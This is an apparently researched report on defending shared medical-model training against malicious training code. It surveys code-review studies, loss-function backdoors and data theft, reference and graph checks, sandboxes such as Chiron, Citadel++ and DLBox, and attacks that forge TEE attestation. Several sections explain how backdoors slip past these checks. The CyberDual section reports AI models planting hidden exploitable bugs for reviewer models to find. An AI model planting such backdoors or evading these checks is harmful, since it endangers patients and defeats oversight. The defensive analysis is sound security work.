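Telling people to look for security problems made a large difference, but giving them checklists made no significant further difference. The one person who found the password without being prompted worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

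Even the prompted reviewers missed the logged password more than half the time. Similarly, in a 2013 experiment, none of 30 paid developers found all seven known flaws in a small web application. More experienced developers weren't necessarily better, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

If the reviewers at three hospitals each have a 46% chance of finding a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.54³, or about 16%. If nobody tells them to think about security, that rises to 0.97³, or 91%. But their mistakes probably aren't independent, since many of Braz and colleagues' volunteers missed the weak hash because they didn't know enough about the subject. *SeRe* (2026) summarises Thompson and Wagner's study of 3,126 open-source projects, in which projects with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities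 but the number of reviewers made little difference. A thorough review by one hospital may therefore be more useful than quick reviews by all three.

Reviewers don't usually think about security unless asked to. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182, and most didn't immediately mention security as something they focus on. *SeRe* cites a finding that only 1% of review comments on Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, concerned security.

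All these studies concern ordinary software, and their experiments used the kinds of flaws that programmers make by accident, whereas a dishonest start-up would try to hide its flaw. The little evidence on machine learning code is no more encouraging. Only one of Kim and colleagues' 30 students found the malicious part of their assignment, and 37% of the professional reviewers in the study that Childress and colleagues describe noticed an addition to a network's structure. However, the hospitals could pay a specialist to spend weeks on the code. Two security engineers tried Braz and colleagues' task before the experiment, and each found both flaws.

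### Who reads the code of a downloaded model?

Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey in which over 64% of participants admitted to using outside code without inspecting it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) report this survey in *LoneNeuron*. They asked people how they check machine learning models from the internet or other outside sources, and received 400 replies.

| Group | Replies | Would read the source code |
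|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 199 | 44.6% |
| Practitioners | 91 | 21.8% |
| Students | 75 | 19.4% |
| Security researchers | 35 | 54.8% |

On average across the four groups, about 65% did not say they would read the code, which matches the cited figure. Among the security researchers, nearly half did not. The word "uninspected" makes this sound worse than it was, because many of the 65% would check the model in some other way, such as measuring its accuracy. Only 22.0% of the researchers and 27.6% of the practitioners would use a model without any check. The replies are self-reported, so the share who really read the code may be lower.

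### Why training code is hard to review

The flaws in Braz and colleagues' Java program are wrong in any context, but a reviewer of training code rarely has such a clear case, because honest researchers often write strange loss functions and network structures. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found several task-specific loss computations in each of three of the most popular PyTorch projects, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai. The extra layers in Chen and Pattabiraman's attack resemble ones that other researchers have published for good reasons, such as making a model harder to fool.

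The malicious part can also be very short. Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding seven lines to a model's definition.

Programmers often discover that they have broken an ordinary program when its output differs from a known correct answer. Training has no single correct output to compare against, because even two runs of untampered code can produce different weights.

This also makes training code hard to test automatically. In 2020, the tests in the three PyTorch projects checked only the *shape* of the loss, that is, whether it was a single number or a list of a certain length. A malicious loss function also returns a single number, so it passes these tests.

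Checking the value of the loss on a fixed example would be better, but an attacker could get round that too. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, the attack code did nothing until the loss fell below 2. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to 1,000 kinds of object has a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so a test using that model would never trigger the attack, and the loss would be correct.

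### Comparing the training code with a simple version

The hospitals could instead run the comparison during the real training. They would need a *reference implementation*, a short program that computes the same loss as simply as possible, even if slowly. At some steps, they would give it the same weights and batch as the start-up's code and compare the results. No published experiments seem to test this as a defence against malicious training code, so what follows is inferred from how the attacks work.

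Suppose that on some batch the blind backdoor's code computes a main loss of 0.30 and a backdoor loss of 2.00, and weights them 0.8 and 0.2. It returns 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 2.00 = 0.64, while the reference returns 0.30, a difference too large to be rounding error.

The secret-stealing attack would pass this test because it cancels its hidden loss out of the total, so the hospitals would also have to compare the gradients. In the earlier example with a single weight, the reference would give a gradient of 0.3 and the start-up's code would give −0.2. The hospitals would need to compare every layer, since this attack usually changes only the later ones, and they would need a batch on which the code was training on a secret.

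Each comparison repeats a whole training step, so checking one step in a hundred adds about 1% to the computing time. A run of 5,000 steps would then have 50 checks. If the code attacks one batch in ten, the chance that all 50 checks miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if it attacks one batch in ten only during the last fifth of the run, 2% of the steps are malicious, and the chance of missing them all rises to 36%. Checking one step in ten would reduce this to below 0.01%.

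The hospitals should choose which steps to check at random, after the start-up's code has produced its gradients. Otherwise, the code could produce honest gradients only on the steps that will be checked. The checking program also has to run where the training code can't alter it, and both programs have to use the same random numbers, because honest code often switches off random parts of a model during training.

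If the detector has only two possible answers, the hospitals should probably just train with a loss function they trust, because the standard loss takes one line of code. Comparing the start-up's loss function with the trusted one is more useful when the start-up has a good reason to write something complicated, such as speed, and the simple version would be too slow for the whole run.

### Comparing the computation graph

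Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own proposal looks for the trace that the extra run of the model leaves in the computation graph. The check goes like this:

1. An expert builds the graph from code they trust and examines it.
2. The expert signs the graph, and the publisher releases it with the model's code.
3. At every training step, a program compares the graph behind the loss with the signed one. They have to match exactly.

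The checking program has to check every training step, because a backdoor can work well even if the code trains it on only some steps. Counting calls to the loss function isn't enough, since the attack code can do the same arithmetic without calling it.

Their prototype displayed visibly different graphs for a normal and a backdoored object recogniser. They did not report how often the check would catch attacks or raise false alarms across many models.

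The check assumes that the attacker controls only the code that computes the loss, and that the signed graph can be trusted. These assumptions fit an attack by a library supplier, but not one by the start-up, which wrote everything. The start-up could supply a graph that already contained the backdoor, and the expert would again have to judge whether an unusual structure was innocent. The start-up could also leave the graph alone and write to the weights directly. A gradient comparison would miss that too, so the hospitals would also have to check that the weights after each step were the ones the optimiser should have produced.

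Chen and Pattabiraman avoided the extra run by replacing some of the real images in each batch with noise images instead of adding noise images to the batch. Replacing 30% of the images let the attacker identify 99.82% of the training images, and accuracy fell by 1.1%. Replacing 10% still let the attacker identify 80%. With 30% replacement, training time rose by 27% instead of 93%, which made the attack harder to notice from the training time.

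A blind backdoor could probably also evade a check of the computational graph by marking and relabelling part of each batch. The graph records only the operations that gradients pass through on their way to the weights, and adding a mark to an input image isn't one of them.

The table shows which checks should notice each attack. Only the graph result for the blind backdoor comes from an experiment.

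| Attack | Loss compared with reference | Gradients compared with reference | Graph compared with signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind backdoor with an extra run of the model | Yes, on attacked steps | Yes, on attacked steps | Yes, on attacked steps |
| Secret stealing with a cancelled loss | No | Yes, on attacked steps | Probably |
| Noise images in place of real ones | Yes, if the reference gets the original batch | Yes, if the reference gets the original batch | No, if the signed graph already has the extra layers |
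| Scans written into the low-order bits after training | No | No | No |

In the third row, the reference program must get its batch from a data loader the hospitals trust. If the start-up's loader swapped the images first, both programs would compute the same loss on the same wrong images. The last attack happens after the final training step, when all three comparisons have ended.

### Static analysis

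*Static analysis* examines code without running it. Most security scanners look for known dangerous operations, such as running text as a program or opening files unsafely. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* reports that four scanners raised no alerts on its attack, including a general checker for Python, a scanner for weights files and a tool that matches known patterns. The attack only does arithmetic on numbers the code is supposed to handle, so the scanners had nothing to match.

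Scanners for ordinary software also produce many irrelevant warnings. *SeRe* cites a study in which combining several static analysis tools found more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant.

The paper's limitations section suggests that someone who traced the data through the code by hand might find the attack. For the tumour detector, this is a fairly manageable job, because the scans should go into the model, the model's predictions and the diagnoses should go into the loss, and not much else should happen to either. A reviewer, or a program written for the purpose, could look for exceptions:

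- **Scans that reach the loss without going through the model.** Song and colleagues' correlation term does this.
- **Training data that the code keeps after the step is over.** The secret-stealing code needs a store of secrets so that it can train on them repeatedly.
- **Changes to labels or images between the data loader and the model.** Both the blind backdoor and the noise images need these.
- **Anything other than the optimiser that changes the weights or gradients.**

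Some of these checks would also flag harmless code. For example, many image models contain layers that keep running averages of the data from one step to the next, and many training programs flip or crop images at random. Chen and Pattabiraman call for tools that inspect machine learning code automatically, and they expect the main difficulty to be that the same irregular logic can be benign or malicious. But reviewing 20 exceptions, each explained by the start-up, is much easier than reviewing thousands of lines of code.

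### AI models as reviewers

AI models are now good at finding some kinds of planted flaw. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI models hid exploitable bugs in maintenance work on 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. Other models then reviewed the changes, using tools to explore and run the code, and repaired what they found. A reviewer succeeded only if the attacker's exploit no longer worked on the repaired code. The attackers produced 1,088 working attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped 85% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped 88%, and GPT-6-Sol stopped 91%.

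The reviewers missed at most 2.3% of the attacks when the attacker wrote a single change from a task description. They missed between 17% and 24% when the attacker could spread the bug over a history of 50 to 199 real changes. In a separate test on 143 of these attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 90% when it saw only the altered changes and those that depended on them, but 80% when it saw the whole history. The hospitals should therefore insist that the start-up keep its training code short, and should show reviewers each part separately as well as the whole.

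Using several reviewers helped, but less than one might expect, because the three models tended to miss the same attacks. All three missed 28 of the 1,088 attacks, compared with about two if their mistakes had been independent. A reviewer from a different company still caught about two-thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer missed, so it would make sense for the hospitals to use models from more than one developer.

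Many of the attacks that survived looked like fixes for real bugs but left part of the problem in place. Some also dropped the original fix's test, and those attacks got past the Claude reviewers about a third of the time. If the start-up sends a fix on day nine, the hospitals should ask for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

If a reviewer suspects a bug that makes a program crash on certain inputs, they can confirm it by running the code. A backdoor in a loss function doesn't cause a crash, so they can't confirm it that way. This may be part of the reason all the AI reviews in *Secret Stealing Attacks* missed the theft, though the reviewers were also older models.

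The model's printed review from that experiment came closer to finding the attack than its warning about gradients suggests. It credited the code with a "high level of security awareness" because the code checked the hash of its weights file and refused to load certain code from the internet. But it also said it was confusing to build a store of training examples as a cache. That store and the gradient code are apparently two of the main parts of the attack, and the review criticised both as poor engineering. It also recommended putting the gradient code behind a setting, which would have let a user switch that code off and check whether the gradients changed.

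Neither experiment told an AI reviewer to look for hidden training tasks. Since a one-line instruction helped Braz and colleagues' volunteers so much, one might well help AI models too, and the hospitals could try it cheaply.

### False alarms

*CyberDual*'s detection rates cover only code that contained an attack, so they don't show how often the reviewers would flag harmless code. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which language models often raised false alarms and gave different answers to the same question. Language models seem more reliable on narrower questions. In *MalTotal* (2026), researchers checked 347 library functions that a language model had flagged as sensitive, and only 4 of the flags were wrong. But deciding whether a function is sensitive is much easier than deciding whether a whole program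 is malicious.

False alarms matter more when there is more code to check. Suppose one training program in 1,000 is malicious, and a reviewer catches 90% of the malicious ones but also flags 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 programs, the reviewer would flag about 50 honest ones and probably the malicious one. A company that screened every update to every library would soon ignore the warnings. The hospitals have only one program to check, so a 5% risk of paying a specialist to investigate a false alarm is acceptable. They can have that specialist follow up every odd remark about gradients, including those an AI reviewer attributes to bad style.

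## Can participants safely accept training code they may not read?

All these checks need the start-up's code, and the start-up may refuse to hand it over. *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) explains that data owners have to read all the code that will run in an enclave before they can trust it, but that the training method in that code may be the most valuable thing its author has. The method includes the design of the model, the choice of optimiser and how the learning rate changes during training. If the hospitals knew all this, they could train next year's model without the start-up.

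The alternative to reading the code is *confinement*, which means running it in a *sandbox* that restricts what it can access and send out. The hospitals then have to trust the sandbox instead of the start-up's code. The sandbox can be public and the same for every customer, so many people can check it.

The start-up might also agree to show most of its code and hide a few parts. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) suggests this for testing finished models. The enclave lets the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The same approach could work for training code.

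### Chiron

An enclave doesn't protect the data from the program inside it. Hunt, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Chiron*, therefore put the author's code in a sandbox inside the enclave. They used an earlier sandbox called Ryoan, which checks a compiled program before loading it to make sure that it can reach the outside world only through the sandbox. With the start-up as the author, training goes like this:

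1. **Set up.** The start-up's code loads. It can use the network and the disk, but it has no scans yet.
2. **Design the model.** The code asks for the scans, and the sandbox cuts off the network and the disk. The code can now examine the scans and choose a model to suit them.
3. **Build it.** The code passes a description of the model and the loss to Theano, a public machine learning library. Theano runs inside the enclave but outside the sandbox, and turns the description into a training program.
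4. **Train.** The start-up's code feeds in the scans in batches, and Theano's program updates the weights.
5. **Finish.** The enclave encrypts the model with the data owner's key and stops the start-up's code.

The hospitals have to trust the processor, the sandbox and Theano, but not the start-up's code.

Malicious training code that can't send messages may still be able to leak information through timing. When several enclaves train a model together, they exchange weights over the network. Encryption hides the contents of these exchanges but not their timing, so the code could signal by speeding up or slowing down. Chiron prevents this by exchanging weights at a fixed rate, but the enclaves then often work with out-of-date weights, which lowers accuracy. With eight enclaves, accuracy on small photos fell from about 88% to between 81% and 87%, depending on the rate.

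The code could still leak information through other signals, such as by varying the number of training steps depending on the data. Hunt and colleagues estimate that such channels can leak dozens of bits. That is far too few to transmit a scan, but one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular person was a patient.

Chiron trained 4% to 20% more slowly than unprotected software when weights were exchanged after every step instead of at a fixed rate. This range is partly an estimate, because no processor on sale at the time had all the features Chiron needed. Chiron couldn't use graphics chips.

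Under Chiron, the code can still store data in the model, but only the data's owner can query the model, so even the code's author can't get the data out. To benefit from this, the hospitals would have to stop giving the start-up a copy of the model.

### Citadel and Citadel++

Zhang and colleagues don't consider a sandbox sufficient, because malicious code could compress the data beyond recognition and send it out through any channel the sandbox allows. They therefore split the training code into two parts. The hospitals read the part that computes gradients from the scans, while the part that combines the gradients and updates the model stays secret.

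Each hospital's scans stay in a separate enclave, and only gradients go to the start-up's enclave. Since a gradient can reveal a lot about the scans behind it, Citadel adds random numbers called *masks*, which cancel out when the start-up's code adds everything up. For a single weight, it might look like this:

| Hospital | Gradient | Mask | What the start-up's code receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | 5.3 |
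| B | 0.1 | −7 | −6.9 |
| C | −0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The start-up's code gets the total of the gradients, which it needs for the update, but not any one hospital's gradient. This protection fails if hospitals A and B tell the start-up their gradients, because it can then subtract them from the total of 0.2 to get hospital C's.

The protections slowed training by a factor of less than 1.73. But Citadel assumes that everyone follows the agreed procedure, even if they try to learn what they can from it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's author could design it to retain data. They suggest either sending the finished model straight to another enclave, so that the author never gets readable weights, or asking a neutral third party to check it.

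*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes Citadel++, a system that removes the need to read any of the code. It keeps both parts of the code secret and confines the part that handles scans. At every training step, that part runs in a new process with a clean file system and only the scans for that step. It can communicate only with the system's own public code. Because it can't keep anything from one step to the next, the secret-stealing attack on language models would probably lose its store of passwords.

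Citadel++ also puts a privacy barrier between the two parts. It caps the size of the gradients, and its masks add up to random noise instead of zero. The noise gives the model differential privacy and protects hospital C even if everyone else colludes. The system stops training when it has used up the agreed privacy allowance. It also discards the hospitals' keys after passing them to the training enclaves, so the start-up can't rerun the training without asking the hospitals.

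Capping works only if each gradient depends on a single scan, and the barrier may not ensure this. In the paper's description, one process receives all the scans for a step, so malicious code could apparently put information about one scan into all 64 gradients of a batch. Running each scan in its own process would prevent this but take longer.

The first version of the paper, from December 2024, put the overhead of the sandbox and its integrity checks at under 24%. The revised version gives a range of 1.9% to 56.2% for the sandbox alone, depending on the model and the batch size. With batches of 64, the sandbox's overhead was 44.3% for a tiny network that recognizes digits and 3.6% for a 12-layer language model. Larger models spend more of their time computing gradients, so the overhead for the hospitals' detector would probably be closer to 3.6%.

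The noise may be a bigger drawback for the hospitals than the sandbox. The paper notes that large models lose too much accuracy when trained from scratch with differential privacy, so its language model started from published weights. The hospitals might also have to start from published weights, and they would then have to trust whoever trained them.

### DLBox

Hur and colleagues restrict how the code may use the data. Honest training looks for patterns that many examples share, so it should treat every example alike. Code that wants to steal a particular scan usually has to give it special treatment. Their system, DLBox, releases the finished model only if the training followed three rules:

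| Stage | Rule | How DLBox checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (changes to the examples, such as flipping them) | Every example goes through the same changes | It records each operation on each example and compares the records |
| Gradients | Every gradient comes from a loss that the code computes in the same way for each example | It analyses the loss function, which may use only the example it receives and no outside variables |
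| Model updates | Only these gradients change the model, and every example contributes | It checks that the training set contains each original example exactly once |

The author's code never handles the data directly. It runs in a separate area of memory and uses references to the scans to have trusted libraries process them. The author must also specify the loss function and the training set in a standard format that DLBox can check.

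Hur and colleagues measured how many training images an attacker could recover from one trained model without DLBox:

| Attack | Small photos (60,000) | Chest X-rays (15,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the images into the weights | 17,060 | 1,853 |
| Training the model to memorise them | 2,470 | 53 |
| Reconstructing them from gradients | 3.32 | 1 |

The DLBox paper reports zero for all of these attacks when DLBox is used. The zeros come from an argument that the attacks break DLBox's rules, not from running the attacks. For example, Song and colleagues' correlation term compares the weights with a chosen list of pixel values, and the gradient rule doesn't allow an outside list. DLBox can't block attempts to reconstruct images from an honestly trained model, but the one method the researchers tried recovered nothing in 100 attempts.

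DLBox slowed training by 4% on average for image models, and by 38% in the worst case, a very small network. It slowed training by about 2% on average for language models.

The rules also exclude some honest methods. If few of the hospitals' scans show tumours, the start-up might want to use those scans more often, which breaks the update rule. Hur and colleagues suggest requiring equal treatment only among examples with the same label. They would also let data owners show the author a limited number of results for debugging, but any examples involved would have to count as leaked.

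A more serious weakness is that code can apply the same function to every example and still single one out. If the start-up already knows part of one patient's scan, it could write a filter that blanks out every scan that doesn't match. Hur and colleagues concede that this satisfies the augmentation and update rules, because every scan goes through the same filter. They expect the damage to be limited to examples that the attacker partly knows.

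Chen and Pattabiraman's membership attack would probably get through too, because it makes a noise image from every training image, but nobody seems to have tested this.

*INTCC* (Bing, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) adapts DLBox's use of references for authors who want to watch and adjust training while it runs. INTCC gives each piece of data one of five sensitivity levels. A result takes the highest level among its inputs, and only approved functions, such as those that add noise or remove names, can lower it. The author sees only results at the lowest level. Fine-tuning a language model had an overhead of about 4.5% with 1,000 examples and under 1% with 10,000.

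With INTCC, the start-up could investigate the brightness bug on day nine without seeing any patient's scan. INTCC would be less reliable for patient letters, because the tool that removes names and other identifying details missed over 4% of those details in a test. Bing and colleagues also leave it to other methods to handle signals sent through timing.

### IOValve

Chiron, Citadel++, DLBox and INTCC run the sandbox and the untrusted code on the same machine, where the code can signal by slowing down shared hardware. In *IOValve*, Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) found that when a program overloaded a machine's memory, the average time for a network message rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds. Someone watching the network could therefore read the code's signal from the delays, even if the traffic was encrypted.

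IOValve moves the sandbox to a programmable network card, which has its own processor and memory. The card sends encrypted packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals, using dummy packets when there is nothing to send. When the card used its own memory, the same overload raised the average time only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

Fixed traffic suits training because the machines exchange similar amounts of data at every step. Lee and colleagues tested it on two machines with one older graphics chip each. Fixed traffic made fine-tuning two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, take 2.1% to 4.1% longer. The overhead shrank as the machines did more computing, so it might be larger on faster chips, which spend less time computing between exchanges.

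IOValve runs existing training software unchanged, which makes it useful against library suppliers. The counterfeit PyTorch package sent out stolen keys in DNS queries, and IOValve would have blocked them because it allows connections only to machines the data owner has named. It offers much less protection against the start-up, which gets its copy of the model openly. The hospitals would also have to trust the cloud company's hardware and its physical security. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a large cloud company would risk its whole business by attacking its customers, although individual employees might still try.

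### Backdoors inside the sandbox

The designers of these systems wanted to keep data from leaving the sandbox, and most of the systems do this fairly well. But a backdoor doesn't need to send any data out, because it is part of the finished model, which the hospitals want to take out of the sandbox and use on patients. A sandbox that leaks no data could still produce a detector that misses every tumour in a scan with a bright mark in the corner.

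Some of the researchers acknowledge this limit. Hunt and colleagues say that the code's author might train an inaccurate model, and they expect users to test it on held-out data. Gu and colleagues' backdoored street-sign detectors passed that kind of test. Lee and colleagues say that IOValve does not protect the correctness of the computation, and Bing and colleagues call their guarantee "narrower than full-program correctness". *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* discusses poisoned models only as a threat that bad data poses to the model's owner.

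Chiron could even make a backdoor easier to hide. The data owner can query the model but learns nothing else about it, so the hospitals couldn't analyse its weights. The start-up's code also prepares each query and returns the model's answer to the user, so the start-up apparently wouldn't need to alter the model. The code could look for the corner mark and replace "tumour" with "no tumour".

In Citadel, the hospitals read the code that computes the gradients, so they could find a backdoor in the loss. But the start-up could put a backdoor in the secret part of the code. That part could contain some public lung scans with the corner mark added, compute a backdoor gradient from them, and add it to the hospitals' total gradient at each step.

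The same attack should work in Citadel++. The privacy guarantee holds no matter what the secret code does to the gradients after noise is added, so the hospitals would get a backdoored detector whose privacy guarantee is still valid.

### Would the blind attack pass DLBox's rules?

DLBox looks more promising because it restricts the training itself. Hur and colleagues tested it only against attacks that leak data, so we have to infer from its rules whether it would stop a backdoor.

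Suppose the start-up uses a simple version of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack, with fixed coefficients. For every scan x with diagnosis y, the loss function makes a marked copy x\*, labels it "no tumour", and returns

ℓ = L(θ(x), y) + L(θ(x\*), "no tumour")

- **Augmentation.** The loss function makes the marked copies, so the original scans all have the same history. The attack passes.
- **Gradients.** The code uses the same formula for every scan. It needs only the scan, its diagnosis and the model, because the mark and the words "no tumour" can be constants inside the function. The attack passes.
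- **Model updates.** Every scan appears once per pass, and the ordinary optimiser applies all the gradients. The attack passes.

So DLBox would probably release the backdoored model. The prototype's checker might reject the code for some other reason, but the rules don't require it to. Some of the refinements would be riskier for the attacker, because code that waits until the loss has fallen, or attacks one batch in ten, treats scans differently depending on when they arrive. But the attack works without these refinements. Training then takes about twice as long, which the hospitals might not notice.

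DLBox could allow the loss function to run the model only once per scan. The start-up could then use a filter like the one Hur and colleagues describe. An augmentation function could add the mark to any scan whose pixel values sum to a multiple of ten, and the loss function could treat any marked scan as "no tumour". Every scan would still go through the same two functions.

Checking whether the code treats every scan alike is a reasonable test for theft of one patient's scan, because the thief wants that particular scan. But someone planting a backdoor doesn't care which scans teach the model to respond to the mark, so their code can treat every scan alike and still plant the backdoor.

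| System | What the author can keep secret | What the system restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron | The model, loss and settings | Network and disk access, the timing of exchanges, who can query the model | Small leaks through training time; backdoors in the model or the query code |
| Citadel | The code that updates the model | The author sees only combined gradients | Participants who help the author; models designed to retain data; backdoors in the secret part |
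| Citadel++ | All the training code and the model | Network, files, memory between steps, each record's influence on the model | Signals through shared hardware; backdoors |
| DLBox | All the training code and the model | Direct access to data, unequal treatment of examples | Filters for a partly known example; backdoors that treat examples alike |
| INTCC | The training code and the record of what it did | Which results the author can see | Signals through timing; backdoors |
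| IOValve | Whatever the data owner agrees to run unread | The destination, size and timing of all network traffic | Data in a model that the author receives; backdoors |

### What the start-up could keep secret

The hospitals could still let the start-up hide some of its method. A secret learning-rate schedule is fairly safe if it applies equally to every scan, since a bad schedule would mostly produce a bad model, which the hospitals would notice. The same goes for the batch size and the choice among standard optimisers. The start-up could supply these settings as a file of numbers and names, and a public program could check that the file contains nothing else.

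The hospitals would have to read, or write themselves, the loss function, the network's structure, the code that loads and changes the scans, and any code that alters gradients. If the start-up's valuable idea is in one of these, a shared auditor could read that part in confidence. A sandbox would still be useful, because it would limit the damage from a leak the auditor overlooked.

If the start-up won't show that code even to an auditor, the hospitals shouldn't use its tumour detector, however good the sandbox is. They could be more relaxed about a model that predicts how many beds they will need next week, because a backdoor in it would be of little use to an attacker and the staff would know by the following week whether the prediction was right. They would still want the sandbox, because this model also learns from patients' records.

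## How can participants check that the agreed code is what ran?

Even if the hospitals have read the loss function, the network's structure and the data loader, and are right that all of it is harmless, the cloud company could still run something else. It might skip some of the training to save money, one of its technicians might copy the scans, or an intruder on its servers might add a backdoor. So far, the hospitals' only evidence about what ran is the attestation report. Its value depends on how much of the software it covers and whether anyone can forge it.

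### From the processor to the training script

Thijsman and colleagues distinguish four levels that the attestation of a virtual machine can reach:

| Level | What it covers | What could still differ from the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The processor and its built-in security engine | Firmware, operating system, libraries, training code |
| 2 | Firmware, including the BIOS that starts the machine | Operating system, libraries, training code |
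| 3 | The kernel, which is the core of the operating system inside the virtual machine | Libraries, training code |
| 4 | System services, language runtimes such as Python, and applications | Whatever the machine loads or does after the measurement |

The most basic reports mainly cover levels 1 and 2, and only at launch. But a virtual machine keeps loading drivers, libraries and scripts afterwards.

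*Measured boot* closes part of this gap. Each program hashes the next one before starting it, and adds that hash to a running total in a virtual security chip:

new total = H(old total, hash of the next program)

If the cloud company swapped the Python interpreter, the altered interpreter couldn't remove its own hash from the total, because nobody knows how to find an input that sets the total to a chosen value.

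Thijsman and colleagues warn that cloud providers don't always give customers evidence for every level, so the hospitals should ask about this before they sign a contract. They should also ask for firmware and boot programs with public source code, since they can't recompute the measurement of a program they don't have.

### Attesting every step

Even a level 4 report describes only what the machine loaded, not what it did over the next two weeks. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own premises. A hospital might start the agreed software, pass attestation, and then skip the data-cleaning step in one round of training, which wouldn't change the launch report.

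VerifiableFL therefore attests each step separately. The hardware signs a record containing the hashes of the step's inputs, its code and its output. With invented two-character hashes, part of a run might look like this:

| Step | Inputs | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A cleans its scans | Raw scans (7c) | Cleaning code (e1) | Clean scans (42) |
| Hospital A trains | Clean scans (42), current model (90) | Training code (b5) | Update (d3) |
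| The server combines the updates | Updates (d3, 18, 6f) | Averaging code (aa) | New model (91) |

Each step's output is listed as an input to a later step. If hospital A had trained on its raw scans, the second record would list 7c instead of 42. An auditor can start from the final model and follow the hashes back to every piece of code used to make it. Producing these records added less than 10% to the training time of three fairly demanding models, including the language model GPT-2.

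The same kind of record would also work on a shared server. If the cloud company replaced the half-trained model overnight, the next morning's input hash wouldn't match the previous day's output hash.

Guo and colleagues run the steps in *exclaves*, which protect a program from tampering but aren't designed to keep anything secret. An exclave keeps its attestation key in separate hardware, whereas many enclaves keep it in memory that software can reach, so a leak of that memory lets an attacker sign false reports. Exclaves work for federated learning, despite the lack of secrecy, because each hospital's scans never leave its premises. On the shared server, the hospitals would still need an ordinary enclave to keep the scans private.

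### Attacks on a server's memory

Attestation is useful only if nobody can steal the key that signs the report or change the measurement that goes into it, but researchers did both in 2025 and 2026.

Several of their attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board fitted between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, so the board captures only scrambled values. But Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that current server processors always turn the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value. If an address holds one bit of a secret key, an attacker who has learned that 0 becomes "f3" there and 1 becomes "8a" can read that bit by watching the wires. Intel describes the WireTap attack as building a dictionary of such matches.

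TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended this to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can sign a report containing any measurement. The researchers also used stolen keys to bypass Nvidia's protection for graphics chips and run AI programs outside any enclave. If the cloud company did this, it could read every scan while the hospitals saw valid signatures.

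Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, describes an attack that redirects memory accesses instead of only observing them. A circuit board makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks unprotected. The attack works only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, found a different way to interfere with DDR5. Their board makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor finding out. The old contents stay where they were and still decrypt correctly, because the encryption has no way to tell old data from new. On Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, this lets a dishonest operator forge a measurement:

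1. **Start a malicious machine.** The operator launches its own virtual machine containing whatever code it likes.
2. **Drop the blank entries.** The trusted firmware tries to write empty entries into a new table that controls which memory the machine can reach. The board discards them, leaving entries that the operator prepared.
3. **Change the measurement.** Those entries give the malicious machine access to the place where the firmware stored its launch measurement. The operator overwrites it with the measurement that the hospitals expect.
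4. **Request a report.** The operator gets a validly signed report that describes the agreed code.

A hospital that checked this report would release its key to the wrong program. The attack works even in TDX's stronger memory-protection mode, but the researchers' attack on someone else's virtual machine works only in the default mode.

### Attacks without an interposer

The hospitals might trust the cloud company to keep strangers out of its buildings. Two attacks from 2026 need no such visit.

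In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) recovered the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. The processor stores this 256-bit secret in fuses that can change from 0 to 1 but not back. It derives a different key for each firmware version by hashing the secret a different number of times, so someone who breaks into old firmware should get only the old key.

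Shen and Qin first used a flaw from 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They found that AMD had stopped software from reading the secret fuses but not from burning more of them. That was enough to work out the secret one bit at a time:

1. Burn one fuse, which sets its bit to 1.
2. Restart the machine and look at the signing key.
3. If the key has changed, the bit was 0. If it hasn't, the bit was already 1.
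4. Move to the next fuse.

After 256 restarts, the attacker has the whole secret and can forge a report for any firmware version. Checking that a report lists the latest firmware therefore doesn't protect the hospitals on these chips, and they should refuse to use them. VerifiableFL's records would probably be no safer on these chips, because an exclave that relied on this security processor would use a key derived from the same secret.

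XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on AMD's protected virtual machines. When a server starts, its security processor fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich redirected those writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. Start-up finished without errors but left part of the real table uninitialised. The researchers could then read and change a protected machine's memory, and they succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless software.

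They ran Mior on one recent EPYC chip. They think two older generations may be vulnerable too, but couldn't test them.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Account of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | A board costing under €50 and access to the motherboard | KU Leuven |
| TEE.fail | Equipment costing under $1,000, physical access, and control of the operating system | The Hacker News |
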